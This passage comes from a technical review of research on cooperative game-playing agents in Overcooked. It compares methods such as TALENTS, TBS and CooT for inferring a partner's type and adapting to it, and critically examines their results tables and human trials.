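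They prove that such a predictor can keep the two beliefs separate if they are independent at the start, which leaves fewer numbers to store. If the first machine has R internal states, and the second has S internal states and X possible actions, a joint belief takes RSX − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take R + SX − 2. If R, S and X are all 3, the joint belief takes 26 numbers and the separate beliefs take 10.

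Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the trained transformer, explaining at least 99.2% of their variation. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one machine with a belief taken from a different sequence and left the other unchanged. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new combination of beliefs implied. Mixing the old belief with the new one produced predictions in between. The transformer was therefore using the information the probes found.

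The method did not work for every pair of machines they tried. Their network was also trained to predict the machines, so an accurate belief about each one directly improved its training score, but an Overcooked agent gets no direct reward for an accurate belief about its partner. The experiment shows that the test is feasible and that a network can keep a separate, usable belief about each agent it observes. It is not yet known whether a recurrent Overcooked agent does the same.

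### Representations that persist from one game to the next

Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, tried to improve what an agent stores and measured whether its play also improved. They distinguish between whether information is accessible in a network, whether changing it alters the network's output, and whether it improves task performance. Most of their experiments involve physical systems such as balls and springs, but one uses the OvercookedV2 layout Grounded Coordination Simple.

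The learner in that experiment is a transformer, not a recurrent agent, and it carries information between episodes with the same partner. It learned to predict a player's actions from recorded games covering 20 partners and about 37 million steps, following the set-up of Jing and colleagues. The transformer condenses each earlier episode into a vector of 32 numbers, combines these vectors, and uses the result alongside the current game to choose an action.

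Dai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between vectors from separate episodes with the same partner. It penalises

I = (1/nd) ‖A − B‖²,

where the rows of A and B are the vectors from n pairs of episodes, and d is the length of each vector. A network could satisfy this term by producing the same vector for everybody. Two further terms prevent that by requiring each entry to vary and discouraging entries from duplicating one another. The comparison agent had these two terms but not the agreement term.

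Neither agent updated its weights during testing. Each played 20 episodes with every partner, 20 of them familiar and two held out, and the scores below are averages over the last 15 episodes. Both held-out partners came from a single training source that had contributed nothing to the recorded games. The distance ratio compares the distance between vectors for different partners with the distance between vectors for the same partner, so a higher value means the vectors separate partners better. The probe error measures how badly a simple readout of the vectors predicts a familiar partner's behaviour.

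| Share of records used | Agreement term | Distance ratio | Probe error | Score, familiar partners | Score, held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | 1.34 | 0.068 | 15.8 | −1.3 |
| 25% | Yes | 1.92 | 0.062 | 17.3 | −3.6 |
| 50% | No | 1.41 | 0.069 | 15.2 | −19.6 |
| 50% | Yes | 2.33 | 0.056 | 15.6 | −1.1 |
| 100% | No | 1.46 | 0.075 | 14.0 | −19.1 |
| 100% | Yes | 2.27 | 0.054 | 15.9 | −20.2 |

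The agreement term made the vectors more distinctive and lowered the probe error at every amount of data. Neither measure improved in a control that paired episodes with different partners, so the gains came from the correct pairing. But every probe still had a higher error than the 0.043 that would come from always guessing the familiar partners' average behaviour.

The agreement term had only a small effect on play. With all the records, it raised the average score with familiar partners by 1.9 points, less than a tenth of one correct delivery. Dai and colleagues trained each version from only three random seeds, and the gains were 4.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points. A 95% confidence interval for the average gain, calculated from these values, runs from about −3.5 to 7.3. All three gains are positive, but three seeds are too few to rule out no effect.

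Results with held-out partners were even less consistent. With all the records, the three seeds gave changes of +9.3, +0.7 and −13.3 points. With half the records, the average rose by 18 points, but the variation between seeds was larger than the gain. Every average with held-out partners was below zero, so the agents would have done better by delivering nothing. Only two partners were held out, so even a large and consistent gain would have been weak evidence about unfamiliar partners in general.

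The table also shows that agents can store more information about a partner without scoring better. As the agents with the agreement term received more data, their probe error fell from 0.062 to 0.054, but their score with familiar partners also fell, from 17.3 to 15.9, though the differences in score may be noise. Dai and colleagues report a similar mismatch in a task about predicting bouncing balls. One of their models held more readable information about how bouncy the balls were than the standard version did, but made larger errors in predicting where they would go.

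## Training methods meant to make agents adapt, tested with agents and people

In Dai and colleagues' experiment, storing more about a partner did not reliably raise scores, so a network seems to need something more to adapt reliably. Researchers have tried training agents with more varied partners, giving agents an explicit estimate of the partner's type, and letting agents' memory carry over from one episode to the next. They have tested some of these methods with people as well as with other agents. When an agent plays with people, a higher team score may mean that the agent adapted, that its style suits most people, or that the people adapted to it.

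### More varied training partners

For their 2019 trial, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent on all five layouts. The first kind had trained by self-play and the second by population-based training. The third had started in self-play and gradually switched to training with an imitation of human players. This imitation had learned from half of the roughly 16 games recorded for each layout, and a separate simulated human, used for testing, had learned from the other half.

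The agents that had trained with the imitation earned significantly more with people than the self-play agents (p = .01) or the population-based ones (p < .01). They scored higher in three layouts and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. The average scores appear only in a chart.

All of these agents were memoryless, yet Carroll and colleagues describe the best ones as more adaptive. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait beside it while a person filled the bottom one. The agents trained with the imitation used whichever pot suited the situation. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents insisted on one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way, whereas the other agents tended to follow a person's choice of route when carrying onions. An agent can do all of this from the current frame, so the trial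 is evidence that agents can be robust without memory, but not that they worked out what kind of person they were playing with.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation for their result, that the agent may just have practised in more kitchen states because the imitation behaves more randomly than a self-play partner. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program that can plan from any state also did much worse with the simulated human than with itself. Gessler and colleagues later showed how much practice in varied states can achieve, which makes the explanation more plausible for the trained agents. The planner had a different problem, because it expected its partner to move optimally and the simulated human was much slower. Its score improved when the researchers gave it the simulated human's exact policy. An accurate expectation of the partner helps,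 but here the planner was given that expectation in advance and did not have to form it during play.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the simulated human, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents carrying soup always took the same route to the counter, even with someone in the way. Unlike the simulated human, people could learn to keep off that route.

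Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, varies the training partners without using human data. The partners include earlier versions of each self-play agent, so they range from beginners to competent players. This should reward an agent for judging its partner's skill, because a beginner needs more help than an expert and a single frame rarely shows which one the partner is. But an agent that does most of the task itself may earn nearly as much reward on average. Knott and colleagues' mixed results with populations show that more variety does not always produce a better agent.

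### An explicit estimate of the partner

Carroll and colleagues suggested learning several models of human players and picking the most likely one during the game. Li and colleagues (2025) built a similar method, TALENTS, in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. It learns its models from the play of trained agents. Their version of Overcooked has two recipes, three cooking stations, time limits on orders and bonuses for quick deliveries. A game lasts 2,400 steps, or four minutes with a human player.

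The method has five stages:

1. Agents from a training population play 500 to 700 games with one another.
2. A variational autoencoder learns from the recordings. Its encoder compresses 50 steps of one agent's play into a vector z of eight numbers. Its decoder uses z and the current observation to predict the agent's next 50 actions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors into strategies. In the kitchen called Open, it found 11.
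4. The main agent trains with partners whose actions come from the decoder. Each episode uses one cluster, and the agent knows which.
5. In a game with a new partner, the agent checks how well each cluster predicts the partner's actions and responds to the best match.

The autoencoder maximises

E[ log p(a | z, o) ] − β KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ),

where τ is a stretch of past play, a is the sequence of actions that followed and o is the current observation. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by β, keeps the encoder's distribution over vectors, q, close to a simple standard distribution, p(z). This helps nearby vectors decode to similar behaviour, which matters because stage 4 generates partners from vectors that no real agent produced.

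The main agent's network computes a score l(a) for each action from the current observation, then adds a learned bias for the partner's cluster c:

l̃(a) = l(a) + b_c(a).

The agent could learn, for instance, to favour washing plates when its partner belongs to a cluster that neglects them. Li and colleagues first tried including the cluster information in the network's observation. The resulting agents behaved too similarly with different types of partner and scored lower.

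#### Choosing a cluster during play

The agent gives each of the K clusters a weight, starting with equal weights. After the partner takes action a, it updates them in two steps:

w̃_c = w_c p(a | z_c, o)^η / Σ_j w_j p(a | z_j, o)^η,

w_c ← (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K.

It then responds to the cluster with the largest weight. With η = 1 and α = 0, the update rule is the Bayesian one described earlier. Li and colleagues set η to 0.2, which makes each action count for less, and α to 0.4, so after every action the rule redistributes 40% of the total weight equally among the clusters.

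With 11 clusters, this sharing keeps each cluster's weight at 3.6% or more, so the agent can return to a type it had almost ruled out. But it also shortens the agent's memory. If five actions in a row are equally likely under every cluster, the differences between the weights shrink to 8% of their former size. The leading cluster still has the largest weight, but a little contrary evidence is enough for another to overtake it.

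The update is a version of an algorithm called fixed share, which guarantees that, with a suitable α, regret grows more slowly than the length of the game. Regret is the extra prediction loss compared with the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, where the sequence may change only a limited number of times. Li and colleagues conclude that, with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. But the guarantee covers only predictions. A cluster might predict 95% of a partner's moves but miss that the partner never delivers soup, so the best-matching cluster could still lead to a poor response.

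#### Results with held-out agents

Li and colleagues compared TALENTS with a best-response agent, which trained directly with a population, and with GAMMA. GAMMA also trains with partners from a generative model, but it has no clusters and does not estimate the partner's strategy during play. The table shows average scores with 12 held-out partners for two training populations, one from fictitious co-play and one containing agents with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as chopping ingredients or washing plates.

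| Training population | Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Best response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| Fictitious co-play | GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 38 | 395 |
| Fictitious co-play | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| Job preferences | Best response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |
| Job preferences | GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 | 388 |
| Job preferences | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |

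In Ring, choosing better training partners helped as much as partner inference. The best-response agent gained 351 points from the change of population, matching TALENTS. In Open, it gained only 43 points from the same change, and TALENTS stayed far ahead. The second population was unusually good preparation for the test because its partners, like the held-out ones, had job preferences.

TALENTS did worse than the best-response agent in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the generated partners in that layout were too ineffective for the agent to earn much reward in training.

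Varying the number of clusters helps separate the effect of inference from that of the rest of the method. An agent with one cluster has nothing to infer, but it still scored 651, while the agent with 11 clusters scored 866. These figures seem to come from Open with the job-preference population. If so, 181 of the 396 points by which the 11-cluster agent beat the best-response agent did not depend on inference. Adding clusters did not reliably raise the score, since the agents with four and 16 clusters scored 620 and 649.

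Li and colleagues do not say whether the best-response agent was recurrent. If it was memoryless, its low scores don't show what a plain recurrent agent could have learned from the same partners.

They also replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had a different preference, and compared TALENTS with a version that updated its weights without sharing. The version without sharing held on to its old estimate and earned less in the second half, much as the counting policy in the lever game was slow to detect a change. Because the two versions differed only in how they updated the estimate, the result shows that the estimate affects how the agent plays.

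#### A trial with 119 people

In the trial with people, each participant played one four-minute game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with the best-response agent, in random order. Li and colleagues slowed the agents to human speed and assigned each participant to one of three kitchens. None of the agents had trained on human data.

Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either alternative. People also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust, but Li and colleagues report these differences only in comparison with the best-response agent. They collected data from 119 people and removed inactive players and anyone who failed attention checks. The reported statistics suggest that about 86 people remained in the score analysis and 64 in the ratings analysis.

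Each participant played with all three agents, so the trial could compare the agents within each person, which Carroll and colleagues could not do. But no one played with a version of TALENTS that had its inference turned off. GAMMA is the closest to such a version, but its training also differs, so the trial can't show how much of TALENTS's advantage came from adapting to individuals.

### Clusters of partners that play well together

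In TALENTS, partners belong together if they act alike. The method in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, called TBS, groups them by how well they work together. For two pairs of agents A and B that trained separately, the similarity is

s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ],

where J is the average score and the subscripts mark the two seats. If each pair scores 200 by itself and the mixed pairs score 50, the similarity is 0.25. This way of grouping ignores differences in behaviour that do not affect the score.

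The researchers then train a separate best-response agent for each cluster, whereas TALENTS uses one network with different biases. They also train recurrent networks to predict what a partner will do next, such as fetching an onion or filling a particular pot, with one predictor for each cluster and a general one trained on all of them. During a game, TBS uses the agent for the cluster whose predictions have best matched the general predictor's since the episode began. It never scores the clusters directly against what the partner did, so it could choose the wrong agent if the general predictor is wrong about an unfamiliar partner.

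#### The case against a single agent

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues for separate agents because training a single agent tends to stop at a fixed, general-purpose policy. Such a policy is easy to find, and the agent must learn several strategies and how to choose among them before it can do better.

A small game illustrates this. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob then guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns him 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and a pass scores 0. He learns the number at the end of the round. Every Alice has her own code. If all codes are equally likely, a Bob without memory can do no better than pass every time. If Bob instead passes when a signal is new and remembers its meaning afterwards, he would average about 12 points with any Alice whose code is consistent.

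Memory is clearly valuable in this game, and one simple rule handles every code, however many there are. Yet as the researchers added more Alices to the training pool, the single agent fell behind TBS, which kept adapting well. The single agent seems not to have learned the rule. The researchers don't state whether it had a recurrent network. If it did, the result is good evidence that training can fail to produce a useful memory even when the reward for one is large.

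In Overcooked, TBS matched or beat the single best-response agent in six of seven layouts when agents saw the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they did not. Its advantage in the Counter Circuit layout grew as the training pool increased from 5 to 75 agents. Removing either the clustering or the inference lowered the average score. However, TBS had more training in total, because each of its specialists appears to have trained for 40 million steps, as many as the single agent. The researchers again do not say whether the single agent was recurrent.

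The held-out partners came from the same training procedure as the familiar ones, with new random rewards, and none of them changed style during a game. This may explain why TBS did better with a longer history, up to the full 400 steps. A long history helps when the partner stays constant, but the partner swap in the TALENTS experiment shows how it can hurt when the partner changes. TBS has not yet been tested with a change of partner or with human players.

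### Memory that lasts from one episode to the next

A recurrent agent whose hidden state resets after every episode has to adapt from scratch to a partner it has already met. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent of the same name the records of its last five episodes with the same partner. The agent is a transformer that reads these records directly instead of compressing them into a hidden state.

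Its training data come from 36 pairs of agents. One member of each pair has a hidden preference, such as an aversion to picking up dishes, and the other has learned the best response to it. In each training example, the transformer receives five episodes C played with one partner and a separate kitchen state s. It learns to name the action â that the best-response agent for that partner would take, by minimising

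−log M(â | s, C).

To succeed, the network has to infer what the partner is like from the recorded episodes. It can't just continue a familiar sequence, because the state does not follow on from those episodes.

In testing, CooT starts with no records, and its weights never change. It adds a record after each episode, dropping the oldest once it has five. Wang and colleagues ran 50 episodes of 200 steps with each of 10 held-out partners, or 15 partners in the kitchen with several recipes.

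#### Scores against recurrent and encoder-based agents

MEP and HSP, the population methods that Ruhdorfer tested, were both recurrent here. PACE and an extended version of HSP used an encoder to compress past episodes into a short vector, and PACE also learns to identify its training partners. The two imitation agents learned from the same best-response agents as CooT did.

| Agent | Access to the past | Coordination Ring | Ring, several recipes | Counter Circuit | Asymmetric Advantages | Bothway Coordination | Average |
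|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 26.2 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 108.8 | 99.0 | 50.8 |
| Recurrent imitation | Hidden state | 28.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 105.5 | 93.6 | 52.9 |
| MEP | Hidden state | 40.3 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 127.4 | 22.8 | 41.8 |
| HSP | Hidden state | 41.1 | 29.4 | 21.4 | 134.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
| HSP with encoder | Encoded episodes | 29.8 | 30.2 | 3.3 | 113.2 | 20.4 | 40.2 |
| PACE | Encoded episodes | 33.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 124.1 | 14.9 | 36.0 |
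| CooT | Full episodes | 38.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 129.5 | 101.9 | 68.8 |

CooT has the highest average, but about three quarters of its lead over HSP comes from the Bothway Coordination layout. The memoryless imitation agent scored almost as much as CooT in that layout, so the lead there probably comes from copying good teachers. Without that layout, CooT averages 60.5 and HSP averages 56.5.

The results from the kitchen with several recipes are stronger evidence that memory helps. The imitation agent scored 9.0 without memory and 22.0 with a hidden state, and CooT scored 46.0. All three learned from the same teachers. CooT also has a different kind of network, so its gain over the agent with a hidden state may not come entirely from the longer record.

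The recurrent agents were a fairer baseline than those in the two studies of partner clusters, but the comparison was still uneven. HSP and CooT used the same kind of training population, and HSP had the advantage of extra rewards for intermediate steps such as filling a pot. But HSP had to learn good responses by trial and error, and its memory apparently covered only the current episode. Wang and colleagues did not test a recurrent agent trained to carry its hidden state from one episode to the next and use it.

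#### How quickly CooT adapts

CooT improved over roughly the first 15 episodes with a new partner, then levelled off. Fifteen episodes is 3,000 steps, or about ten minutes at the speed of the trial with people. TALENTS has to adapt within a single game of 2,400 steps.

Some of CooT's advantage is present before it has any records. In Counter Circuit, it scored 21.3 in its first episode, about the same as HSP's overall average, and averaged 22.7 over the first ten. In Coordination Ring, it scored 29.6 in the first episode and averaged 39.6 over the first five, which looks much more like adaptation.

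A longer record did not always help. In Coordination Ring, average scores were 33.9 with a record of one episode, 34.4 with three, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to outdated information, though some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

They also tested changes of partner, always between episodes. Each partner tended to keep moving, stand still or avoid dishes. After a switch, CooT took one to six episodes, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. Its record holds five episodes, so by the sixth it no longer includes any with the old partner. In the three slowest of the six tests, which took five or six episodes, CooT may have recovered only because the old partner's episodes dropped out of the record. The recoveries within one or two episodes are better evidence that it can detect a change.

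#### How new the test partners were

All the test partners had the same general kind of hidden preferences as the training partners, but Wang and colleagues argue that the two groups were very different. Best-response agents from one group scored poorly with partners from the other, which is good evidence that memorised responses were not enough.

Their second argument is weaker. On a standard measure of how far two policies differ, the training partners were further from the test partners (0.33) than a random policy was (0.30). But a random policy is moderately close to every policy on this measure. For example, if two deterministic policies with six possible actions agree in a third of all states, they are about as far from each other as either is from a random policy, even though they agree twice as often as chance would predict.

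CooT also did best in a football game with three attackers, where it controlled one attacker and unfamiliar agents controlled the other two. It averaged 2.50 goals per episode, compared with 1.97 for the imitation agent and 1.46 for HSP. The imitation agent, which has no memory and learned from the same teachers as CooT, again came second.

#### A trial with 36 people

Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to play eight consecutive rounds in Coordination Ring with each of four agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. The adaptivity ratings are averages, and the last column shows how many people chose each agent as the best partner.

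| Agent | Score | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| CooT | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 |

People clearly preferred CooT, although its adaptivity rating was only slightly above MEP's. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. Scores with trained partners can also be a poor guide to scores with people. In the same kitchen, HSP scored far more than the imitation agent when paired with held-out agents (41.1 against 26.2), but less when paired with people.

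Nine people commented that CooT had adapted to them, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. Such comments are hard to interpret, because three were about the imitation agent, which has no memory and can't learn during play. One participant wrote that it "acts stupid at first but learns very fast," but the participant had probably learned to work with the agent. Eight rounds gave people plenty of time to do this with every agent, and the final scores combine their learning with any adaptation by the agent.

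### General memory or dedicated inference

CooT's results support the view that a general memory is enough if the training is right. CooT has no separate part for identifying partners, yet it beat both agents that encoded the partner explicitly. The encoder seemed to harm HSP, even after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that it kept details that didn't matter for coordination and gave misleading results with new partners. They also tested PLASTIC, an older method that keeps a Bayesian belief over a fixed list of partner types. In Coordination Ring it scored 19.4, less than half the score of plain recurrent HSP. Mon-Williams and colleagues likewise found partner information in an ordinary GRU with no dedicated part for it.

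Supporters of dedicated inference can reply that CooT's results depend largely on how it was trained. CooT learned from 36 teachers, each an expert on one partner, so every training example showed it the correct response to the partner in the record. A recurrent agent that learns only from the team's reward has to discover the responses and how to tell partners apart at the same time, and it may find only a cautious general policy. TALENTS and TBS make the problem easier by separating the two tasks, and both did better than agents that had to learn one response for everyone. Partner labels alone are not enough, though, since PACE also trains with its partners' identities and had the lowest average of all the agents in the CooT comparison.

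The published comparisons can't settle the disagreement because they change the training signal, the length of the record and the type of network all at once. A more direct test would train two recurrent networks with the same partners and a hidden state that persists between episodes, one by reward alone and the other to imitate partner-specific experts. If the imitating network matched CooT, a general memory with better training would be enough.

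It would also help to tell each agent its partner's true type during some test games, after training it to accept that information. A large gain would mean the agent had learned suitable responses but was bad at recognising partners. If the score barely changed, better inference would not help, because the agent would play much the same way with everyone. Li and colleagues ran into a form of this second problem when they supplied the cluster as part of the observation. They had to build the cluster directly into the choice of action to get clearly different responses.
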